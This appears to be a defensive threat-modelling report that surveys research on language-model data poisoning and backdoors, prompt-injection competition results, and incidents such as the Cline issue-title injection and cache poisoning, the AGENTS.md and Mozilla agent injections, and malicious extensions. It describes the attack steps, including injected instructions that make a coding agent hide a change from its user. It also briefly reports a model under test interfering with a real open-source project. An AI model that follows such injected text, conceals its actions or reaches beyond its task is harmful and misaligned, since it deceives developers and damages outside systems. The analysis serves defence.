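To poison pretraining data, an attacker has to get documents into a collection that someone else gathers and filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would get through this filtering. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training datasets, replaced the comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the processing that developers use. They posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harming them.

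- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- 71.9% of those comments survived conversion from web page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the converted pages passed the filters for things like length, language and quality.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

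Their figure includes every page without comments as a failed attempt, although an attacker can see which pages have comments. Without those pages, the success rate is about 4%, or some 6,300 comments. This assumes that every comment section accepts posts from strangers and that the crawler visits the remaining pages, which the attacker can't know in advance.

However, 250 comments may have much less effect than 250 documents, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the 2025 experiments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. A false claim about a company may therefore be easier to get into training data than the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

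### Does later training remove a backdoor?

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions. Many then add preference training, which uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. The 2026 experiments give mixed results on whether these later stages remove backdoors. If they did so reliably, the retailer could worry less about where its base model's data came from.

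In the most worrying experiment, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent, which had 4 billion weights, still produced the attacker's command after all the later training. It did so at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but for only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ability tests, so a normal release test would not have caught the backdoor.

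Counting the attack as a success if it works at least once in 32 tries makes it look more reliable than it is on any single try. A success rate of 8% per try would be enough to reach 93% (1 − 0.92^32). But an agent that many people use all day gives the trigger many chances to work.

The dose was also much larger than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 short documents. The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, tested with the rare trigger in a single training run, and the backdoor then worked on 1.4% of prompts. This shows that a small dose can have some effect, but not that 250 documents could take over an agent. The experiments also can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The attacker needed only the ability to get documents into the pretraining data, but nobody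 has shown an outsider placing half a million of them.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a model's fine-tuning data so that a trigger phrase made it comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then seemed to remove the backdoor, cutting the rate to nearly zero, but Sanderson and colleagues conclude that it had disabled the backdoor without erasing it. When they poisoned both stages, with 0.5% of the refusals and up to 1% of the preference pairs, the rate rose to nearly 100%. A team that tested each dataset separately could conclude that neither was much of a threat.

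Both experiments took their preference data from the same public collection, which is used to train models to give harmless answers. Such training directly opposes a backdoor for harmful requests but has little to do with a command that follows a file path. This could explain why it suppressed the first backdoor and left the second almost untouched.

Findings on model size also conflict. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model but less than 15% in one with 709 million weights. All of these models are small by current standards, so we can only guess whether either trend holds for the leading models.

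The retailer fine-tunes on its tickets last, so no training on clean data follows. If it later lets customers rate the answers and trains on the ratings, the same customers could influence both stages. Attacking both stages worked for Sanderson and colleagues, although they assumed an attacker who could replace the examples outright.

Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering training data can catch every poisoned document, and they consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. The refund tool's checks already do this, and they work the same way whether a backdoor or an email prompted the action.

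### Getting training data out through queries

The evidence on extraction is less useful to the retailer. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which language models had memorised training data. They warn that this data can include an organisation's own records used for fine-tuning. The retailer can conclude that the threat is real, but it can't tell how often its model would reveal a ticket, which depends on the model, how often the archive repeats a detail, and how long the training runs.

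An attacker needs only the ability to ask questions, which every customer has. The retailer can measure the risk by adding a few hundred tickets with invented names and addresses to a test copy of the archive and fine-tuning a model on it. It can then ask the model questions that might make it reveal those details. Any invented address that appears in an answer must have come from the training data. The test gives a minimum estimate of the risk, because a patient attacker may think of better questions.

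Model theft matters less here, since anyone can download the base model from the hub. A thief would gain only what the fine-tuning added.

### Prompt injection, once and repeatedly

Prompt injection has been measured much better. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

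The rules gave attackers more information than most would have in practice. They could see the conversation before the injected text, knew which action they had to cause, and got immediate feedback. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Someone who emails the retailer can't see the agent's instructions or tools, but they know their own order number, can guess that a refund tool exists, and will soon learn whether the money arrives.

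The 0.5% could also be too low for the retailer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user, but the retailer loses £80 whether or not the agent mentions the refund in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment test in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 gives harmful actions in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate.

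The rate also includes the failed attempts people made while looking for an attack. Attacks that had worked once were much more reliable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. An attacker could therefore practise on another model before emailing the retailer.

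Later tests measured what happens when an attacker keeps trying. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
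| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | Not given | 16.5% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | Not given | 20.0% after 15 |

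Only the last four rows are comparable with each other, so the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is real on that test, but the difference between 63% and 2.0% does not measure progress. The two rows for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters, since the model resisted every attack in one and usually failed in the other.

The first row also shows why a team can't simply multiply up from one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would succeed 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% within 100:

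1 − 0.953^10 = 38%

1 − 0.953^100 = 99%

The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably fail almost every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others. The formula for independent attempts is a reasonable warning that repeated attempts raise the risk, but it overestimates that risk when the attempts are similar. A team that needs a figure for 100 attempts should measure it directly.

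These tests assume that the attacker can put text where the agent will read it and can try again after a failure. Anyone with an email address can do both by emailing the retailer, unless the retailer limits how many emails it accepts from each sender and notices when a stranger opens new accounts.

Comparing developers is harder. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of agent and included repeated attempts. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of agent, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Most of the table's figures for rival models come from a passage about Anthropic's own model. They may be accurate, but Anthropic has an interest in the comparison.

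### How the defences held up

For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, added safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. An agent with a refund tool would still be unsafe if those safeguards were its only protection.

Opus 5 did far better as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% (3/129, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). Attackers look for situations the testers missed, and Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have easily beaten defences that once reported an attack success rate of zero. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

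*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) reports a smaller experiment comparing a filter that blocks known attack phrases with limits on how much a user can request. After a model reworded the attacks, the filter's blocking rate fell by 15 percentage points for attempts to override the target model's instructions and by 25 for attempts to reveal them. The limits worked as well as before because they don't depend on wording.

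This is weak evidence, because most of the targets were simple programs that imitated a model, and the tests covered only five of the ten categories in OWASP's list for language model applications. One success was partly accidental, because the limit of five requests a second stopped a data leak halfway through a sequence of requests, and a slower attacker might have completed it. Still, the result supports having the refund tool check the warehouse records, which an attacker can't change by rewording an email.

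### Threats on a list and threats somebody has tested

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) separates the threats to agents that people have described from those that researchers have tested. It identifies 32 families of threats from 66 studies, then closely examines 22 studies in which researchers attacked a working agent and published at least some of their materials.

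| What the 22 studies covered | Number |
|---|---|
| Single agents | 16 |
| Several agents working together | 6 |
| At least one defence | 7 |

Most of the testing covered prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Far less covered human oversight, compromise that persists across sessions, or failures that spread through a whole system. The retailer's threat model includes at least two of these less-tested threats: the employee who approves refunds too quickly and the false note that affects a later conversation.

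The gap may be smaller than it appears from those numbers. Baek and colleagues left out studies that published no materials, and say that their counts do not describe the whole field. They also excluded work on poisoning and extraction that did not involve an agent, so a threat missing from their 22 studies can still have good evidence elsewhere.

They recommend distinguishing three kinds of attack success: changing what the model writes, changing what the agent tries to do, and causing verified harm in the outside system. Souly and colleagues measured changes in what the model writes. Hu and colleagues counted commands that an agent wrote, and the Gray Swan competition mostly counted actions in simulated systems, so both come closer to measuring what the agent tries to do. For the retailer, the refund tool's checks can keep an agent's attempted action from causing harm.

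A lack of tests is no reason to rate a threat as unlikely, and some of the missing tests would be easy to run. To test its reviewer, the retailer could add 20 false refund requests to a week's queue, with payments switched off for those 20, and count how many the reviewer approves.

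## Incident reports: AI agents in the delivery pipeline

In February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. Cline's maintainers used an AI agent in their delivery pipeline to sort incoming bug reports, and anyone could send it text. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, had warned them about this risk nearly seven weeks before the unauthorised release. Khan, the maintainers and several security companies have published accounts of the case that differ on some points.

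### From a public issue to the release credentials

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public fault report or request. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added a job that ran whenever somebody opened an issue. The job copied the issue's title into a prompt for Anthropic's model Claude, which then looked into the issue and replied. Sorting issues requires very little access, but Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists tools that let Claude read and change files, browse the web and run any command on the job's temporary machine.

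The maintainers had also given the job read-only access to the code, and the only secret it could reach directly was the Claude API key. A reviewer who looked at this job alone might have concluded that a hijacked agent could at most run up API charges and post silly replies.

The issue-sorting job could affect other jobs through GitHub's cache, where automated jobs can save downloaded libraries so that later jobs don't have to download them again. All jobs that run on a project's main branch share this cache. Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version, loaded its libraries from there, so it would run whatever files the issue-sorting job had left in their place.

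An attacker could replace files in a GitHub cache even though no job can overwrite a cache entry. GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB, so the attacker could fill it with junk and then put their own files where the deleted ones had been. This was much harder until 20 November 2025, because GitHub cleared the cache only once every 24 hours. A team that had judged its cache safe enough in October would have had to reassess it in November, even though its diagram had not changed.

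The nightly job held credentials for three of Cline's four publishing channels. Two were for marketplaces that distribute code editor extensions, and the third was a token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. All three credentials could also publish full releases, because the marketplaces tie a credential to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for nightly and full releases.

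### What Khan tested

Khan tested only the first step, on a copy of Cline's repository and with his own key for Claude. He opened an issue and used its title to instruct Claude to install a package. In every attempt, Claude installed the package, which ran a script that Khan controlled. He doesn't say how many attempts he made.

The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest hijack rate in the Gray Swan competition, at 0.5%. Coding agents install packages all the time, so this request may have looked less suspicious than the harmful actions in the competition. A team that relied on the 0.5% figure would have badly underestimated the risk in this job.

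Khan based his account of the later steps on Cline's public job files and on his own earlier work, in which he had used the same technique to poison GitHub caches with a tool he wrote. He did not try to take Cline's real credentials. His report is therefore an attack experiment for the first step and a design analysis for the rest.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried three more times and got no answer beyond a ticket number, so he published the problem on 9 February. Cline removed the issue-sorting job within 30 minutes.

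### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used Cline's npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool, according to Cline's own account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). The program was identical to the previous version, but the package now contained an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the same machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions.

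The token still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong one on 9 February. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Cline received a second warning on 10 February, when Khan forwarded an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all. Rizwan says staff now have to check the credential itself, for example by testing that it no longer works. A threat model that lists "revoke the token" as a response should include that test.

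Provenance could have stopped the release from spreading. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that earlier releases had signed provenance statements but version 2.3.0 had none. His company's monitoring flagged it 14 minutes after publication. According to Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, Cline had adopted this safer way of publishing but left the older tokens active, so npm accepted the release. Plate advises developers to be suspicious when a package suddenly loses its provenance, but admits that they can check by hand only the packages they choose themselves, not the hundreds of others those packages bring in.

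### How the thief got the token

Nobody has published proof of how the token left Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) gives the most detailed reconstruction. Bargury searched public archives of GitHub activity with the help of an AI tool and found that an unknown account had opened an issue in Cline's real repository on the evening of 27 January, US Eastern time. The issue's title was modelled on those in Khan's test copy, which was public at the time. Bargury says with "high confidence" that this account stole the credentials and later published the release. Khan similarly said, in an update quoted by *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, that someone else had found his test and used it against Cline.

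The archives show that somebody tried the attack. They are weaker evidence that it worked, because the account's owner or GitHub removed the scripts that the issue led to, and Bargury couldn't recover them. He also dates the theft to 10:51 p.m., when the account opened the issue. That is too early for Khan's route, because the nightly job runs at about 9 p.m. Eastern time and the attacker would have had to wait for the next evening's run. Khan did see odd failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that were consistent with a poisoned cache, but he could not tell how the files had got there.

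Other accounts range from certainty to caution:

- Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats the publisher of version 2.3.0 as having exploited the flaw that Khan found, and so does The Hacker News (2026).
- AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) qualifies the same claim with "reportedly".
- SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) points out that nobody has publicly confirmed the method.
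- Rizwan, who could draw on Cline's internal records, explains what an attacker could have done and stops short of saying that this one did it.

SafeDep's caution seems right, although Khan's route is the most likely explanation. This matters when citing the case, because if the token leaked another way, the release is an example of a company failing to revoke a credential, and the prompt injection is a separate flaw in the same pipeline. Cline had to fix both problems however the token leaked.

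### How many machines it reached

The headline of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) is based on Likhith's figure of about 4,000 downloads, which could be higher or lower than the number of machines. Build servers and security scanners also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, while a company that keeps its own copy of a package may download it once and install it on many machines.

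The figure is close to Cline's ordinary traffic. Plate gives 418,545 downloads over the 30 days to 17 February, which for eight hours comes to:

418,545 / 30 / 3 = about 4,650

Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News, but the article includes no number from Microsoft, and Cline gave none either. Installations numbered in the thousands at most, unless company copies spread the package further.

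The companies also differ on how much harm the attack did. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with wide access to the machine. Plate replies that version 2.3.0 installed OpenClaw without starting that background program, and he compares the attack to a prank. Plate has the better case on the harm actually done. But whoever held the token could just as easily have published something that steals passwords, so a team rating the threat to its own pipeline should go by what the token allowed.

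### The pipeline as a data-flow diagram

The diagram below shows Cline's pipeline before the fix. It has two external entities (GitHub users and the package registries), two processes (the issue-sorting job, which contains the agent, and the nightly release job) and three data stores (the issues, the cache and the publishing credentials).

| From | To | What the flow carries |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub user | Issues | A new issue and its title |
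| Issues | Issue-sorting job | The title, which goes into the prompt |
| GitHub user | Issue-sorting job | Code that the agent downloads and runs |
| Issue-sorting job | Cache | Files for later jobs |
| Cache | Nightly release job | Libraries |
| Publishing credentials | Nightly release job | The three credentials |
| Nightly release job | Registries | A new version of Cline |

STRIDE per element gives 46 candidate threats:

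2 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 46

An obvious trust boundary separates GitHub users from everything else. A second one runs between the two jobs, because they have different privileges, and both cache flows cross it. These are the threats that made up the attack:

| Step | Letter | Threat | Who should have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title enters the prompt | E | The text acts as a command, so its author gains the agent's abilities | Someone who knows about prompt injection |
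| The agent runs outside code | E | The job has far more permissions than sorting issues requires | A classical review |
| The issue-sorting job writes to the cache | T | A job with few privileges replaces files that the release job will run | A classical review |
| The release job reads the credentials | I | Code from the cache copies them to the attacker | A classical review |
| A registry accepts a release | S | Anyone with a nightly token can publish a full release as Cline | A classical review |

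It is easy to say in hindsight that the five threats should have been found, because they are no longer mixed in with 41 others. The cache was also harder to spot than the diagram suggests. Willison (2026) says the two jobs used the same cache key, which a reviewer could notice by comparing their files. But Khan and Rizwan both explain that a job can write to the cache even if its configuration never mentions caching. Someone who drew the diagram from those files would therefore have left out the arrow from the issue-sorting job to the cache. Including it required specialist knowledge of GitHub's caching rules, which are unrelated to AI.

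The first step is different because the title went only into a prompt. Engineers have long known that a stranger's text can end up inside a command. Bargury found that the day before the account approached Cline, it had attacked a test repository at the software company New Relic, where a job pasted the name of a code branch straight into a command. An engineer who checked Cline's job for the same mistake would not have found it, and could reasonably have moved on.

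Even so, a reviewer who had never heard of prompt injection could have protected the release by asking what the issue-sorting job could do if somebody took it over. Rizwan now calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run any command. Khan recommended removing that ability, keeping caches out of any job that holds publishing credentials, and publishing nightly versions as a separate package with its own credentials.

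Snyk argues that neither AI security nor ordinary pipeline security handles such a chain well alone, because a prompt injection scanner won't detect a poisoned cache and a pipeline security guide won't cover attacks written in plain English. Both are needed to find every step. But the steps sit under an AND node in an attack tree, so the defender has to block only one. Keeping the cache out of the release job would have closed this route to the credentials, even though the agent would have remained as easy to fool.

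### Instruction files and setup guides

Besides issue titles, coding agents read AGENTS.md, a file in many projects where developers tell agents how to build the code and which conventions to follow. Agents treat the file as trusted, so anyone who can write to it can instruct them.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's red team wrote a malicious library and used it in a small program that prints a greeting. A developer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the greeting. When the library ran, it checked whether it was inside Codex's environment and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program. The file also told Codex to describe the change as the one the developer had requested, and to leave a comment asking other AI tools not to mention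 the delay in their summaries. Codex's lack of internet access did not prevent the attack because the library was already part of the project.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, according to the AI-generated summary that NVIDIA published with the post. OpenAI is right about access, because the library could already run code in that environment and could have altered the program directly, as NVIDIA accepts. But the attack also helps hide the change by presenting it as the agent's work, with a summary that matches the request. The delay is still visible in the changed lines, but a developer who reads only the summary may approve it. NVIDIA recommends pinning each dependency to an exact version and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes.

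Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a second demonstration, by researchers from Mozilla's 0DIN programme, that needs no compromised dependency. The attack starts with a repository containing ordinary-looking setup instructions. An agent that follows them installs a package, which fails on first use and displays an error message with a command to fix it. The agent runs the command, which fetches text from an internet record that the attacker controls and executes it. The attacker can then run commands on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges.

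The researchers say that code review and scanning tools have nothing harmful to find in the repository, because the malicious code arrives only when the command runs. This is literally true but a little generous, since the repository does contain a script that executes whatever commands it finds in an outside record, and a careful reviewer would ask why. A person in a hurry could fall for the same trick. An agent may fall for it more often, because people use agents to handle errors unprompted, but the demonstration didn't measure this. The researchers want agents to show what a command will actually execute, and they advise developers to treat setup instructions from unfamiliar projects as untrusted code.

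| Case | Text the agent obeys | What the attacker needs first | Whose privileges the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | An issue title | A GitHub account | The issue-sorting job's |
| NVIDIA | AGENTS.md | Malicious code in a dependency | The coding agent's |
| Mozilla | Setup instructions and an error message | A developer who opens the project with an agent | The developer's |

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden prompts in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and projects. A pipeline diagram should therefore include a data flow for every text that a coding agent reads, including error messages, which few people would think of as input from a stranger.

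### How often does this happen?

The Cline case doesn't show how common these attacks are. It became public because the release appeared on an open registry and because Khan had been watching the project's job records. If someone used the same method to copy a company's private code, outsiders might see no trace of it. Nobody in these reports counts how many pipelines let strangers trigger an agent, so the rate of attack can't be calculated. Bargury saw three accounts trying similar attacks on New Relic's test repository, but New Relic had set it up to invite them.

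Prevented attacks are even harder to count, because if a reviewer at another company removed an issue-sorting agent's command-line access in January, that company has no incident to report. Rizwan doesn't say whether anyone at Cline drew up a threat model for the job, so a review may have missed the problem or never taken place. The retailer could reasonably take the case as proof that the flaw exists in real pipelines, then judge the likelihood of an attack from its own exposure, starting with whether strangers can write anything its coding agents read.

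### Agents as a source of threat

In 2026, AI developers' own agents also reached outside systems during tests and training, without an outside attacker directing them. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one case, in which a model under test interfered with a real open-source project.

Lists of threat sources usually contain outsiders, dishonest employees and thieves with stolen passwords, and they should now include AI agents. Some organisations already treat agents as possible insider threats, which covers an agent that obeys a malicious email. This approach should also cover an agent that does harm while pursuing the task its developers set. A team doesn't have to decide whether the agent intended anything, because Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat includes harmful events that nobody intended.

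Test environments therefore need their own threat models. Teams tend to leave them out of threat model diagrams because they serve no customers and earn no money, yet an agent under test may have powerful tools, few safeguards and a task that rewards persistence. The agent might also attack people outside the organisation, whom most threat models treat only as potential attackers.

Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent on a copy of last month's mailbox with payments switched off. If the email tool is still on, the agent can write to real customers about refunds they never requested. On the diagram, this is a flow from the test to an external entity, and the team can remove it by sending all test messages to a mailbox of its own. Other responses follow in the same way:

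- The test uses invented credentials, so that the agent can't use real ones if it finds them.
- The network blocks every outside address except those on a short list.
- The logs go to a machine that the agent can't reach.
- Someone watches the test and has the authority to stop it.

The second of these has a drawback. An agent that sorts faults or installs software needs the internet to do its job, so testing it without internet access reveals less about how it will behave in use. The team can build copies of the outside services the agent needs, which takes time, or give the agent access to a few real addresses and accept that it might misuse them.

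## Counts and incidents: packages, models and tools from outside

The retailer's developers install far more software than they write, including a base model, libraries for the agent program, extensions for their code editors and plugins for their coding agents. Cline's unauthorised release was one malicious package among many. Several organisations have tried to count the others, or at least the weak points that attackers could use. Many of these organisations sell a remedy for what they count, which is a reason to check what they counted as a flaw, although their figures may still be right.

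### Model files that run code

Many Python programs save models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects in a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and some of those instructions call functions. An honest file uses them to rebuild tables of weights. An attacker can use them like this:

1. The file names a function that runs operating system commands.
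2. It supplies a command, such as one that downloads a program from the attacker's server.
3. The loader calls the function with that command, before anyone has asked the model a question.
4. The loader carries on and rebuilds the genuine weights, so the model works normally.

The safetensors format prevents a model file from running code when it is loaded. The file contains a header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and then the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and calls no functions from the file. Some pickle loaders offer weaker protection by refusing any function that isn't on an approved list. Neither measure covers the Python code that some models need to run and that suppliers publish alongside the weights.

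A safe format doesn't prevent a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the numbers. Suppose a tiny model scores refund requests like this and approves any score above 5:

score = 0.2a − 0.7b + 9t

Here a and b are ordinary features of the request, each between 0 and 1, and t is 1 if the trigger phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The score never exceeds 0.2 without the trigger, because the last term is then zero, but is always above 5 when the trigger is present. The loader would not reject the 9, since it is as valid a number as the 0.2.

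### Scans of model hubs

Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, lets security companies scan the files it hosts. In *4M Models Scanned* (2025), Hugging Face and Protect AI, which sells model scanning, reported on the first six months of their partnership. By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, about 3.7% of the scanned repositories had at least one issue.

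This counts files that could do something dangerous. A pickle file that calls an unusual function may come from an attacker or from a researcher who writes untidy code, and a scanner that only looks for the call can't distinguish the two. Someone has to work out what the code does before calling a model malicious.

JFrog, another company that sells scanning, reported a smaller count of about 100 models with a genuinely harmful payload, such as code that gives an outsider control of the machine (Cohen, 2024, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face Models with Silent Backdoor*). This doesn't establish that there were 100 attackers, since security researchers also upload such files to see what gets through.

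The two counts come from different years and used different methods, so their ratio is not the share of unsafe models that are malicious. Both are also old for a hub that grows this fast. They still support a rule that the retailer refuse pickle files whenever the supplier offers the same weights in a safer format. Neither scan looked for backdoors in the weights themselves.

### LiteLLM and the scanner in its pipeline

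LiteLLM is a library for sending requests to many language models. In March 2026 someone published two backdoored versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Help Net Security, reporting on OWASP's 2026 survey of agent security, says the backdoor stayed up for three hours, with nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. Many of the people affected may never have chosen LiteLLM, because dozens of agent frameworks install it as a dependency.

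The attacker had a publishing token for LiteLLM and, according to the same report, took it through Trivy. LiteLLM's developers had added Trivy, which scans software for security flaws, to make their releases safer. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had a compromised setup on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs.

Reports disagree about who was responsible. Help Net Security blames hackerbot-claw, an attack bot that it says needed no human direction after its launch. Pillar Security describes hackerbot-claw breaking into Trivy's pipeline and stealing credentials for an extension marketplace. But according to an article published by the consultancy Thoughtworks, the security company Wiz attributes the attacks on both Trivy and LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP. Wiz found that the attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems.

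These accounts are partly compatible. The bot may have broken into Trivy first and the group followed, or the group may have run the bot. Wiz's attribution for LiteLLM is more specific because it comes from tracking a group across several victims. The claim that a bot compromised LiteLLM without human direction is unproven, and a threat model shouldn't depend on it.

The attack route matters more to the retailer than the attacker's identity. On a diagram, the scanner is a process that runs outside code, and any credential the scanner can read can flow to that code. An engineer who thinks of the scanner as a defence may never apply STRIDE to it. The retailer can run the scanner in a job that holds no publishing credentials, much as Cline could have kept its cache separate from its release job.

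One part of the campaign was less familiar because the malicious program included instructions in English, meant for the victim's own coding agent to carry out. Pillar Security reports that the bot used the stolen marketplace credentials to publish a malicious editor extension, which started any coding agents it found on a developer's machine in their most permissive mode. The extension then prompted them to collect and send out SSH keys (files that let a developer log in to other machines) and other secrets.

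The bot also tried to subvert a project's reviewing agent by replacing its instruction file. Claude Code detected the attempt and refused within 82 seconds, and Pillar calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it ran. This is encouraging, but it is a single refusal, and the injection tests with repeated attempts give no reason to expect that the next attempt would also be refused.

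### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor, a code editor with AI features, has its own marketplace for extensions. Cursor's notice of 29 October 2026, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, reports that altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, were on that marketplace from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users were affected.

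Researchers at Phorion, a company that makes security software for Macs, analysed the second version. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) gives their findings. The attacker had put new code at the top of the extension's main file, so it ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It did four things:

- It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the machine.
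- It opened a connection out to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back in.
- It installed a startup script, so removing the extension did not remove the malware.
- It sent details of the machine, with the names of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or tokens. It did not send their values.

The backdoor mostly failed because the attacker could log in only if the machine's SSH service was on, and on most machines the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn it on. On Macs, a faulty check also made the malware skip the attempt to turn on SSH. Phorion warns that a Mac with remote login already enabled was open to the attacker. The malware's other steps worked, so an affected developer still has to clean the machine and replace its credentials.

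Early reports disagreed about where the extension had come from. Phorion said it had found the package on Open VSX, an open marketplace that many editors use. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that the Open VSX copy was compromised, and Cursor said in its notice that the problem was in its own marketplace. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no malicious copies on its marketplace or on npm, and that Anthropic told Microsoft its own systems had not been breached. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt its marketplace, so it evidently took seriously the possibility that the attacker had gained access to the marketplace's systems.

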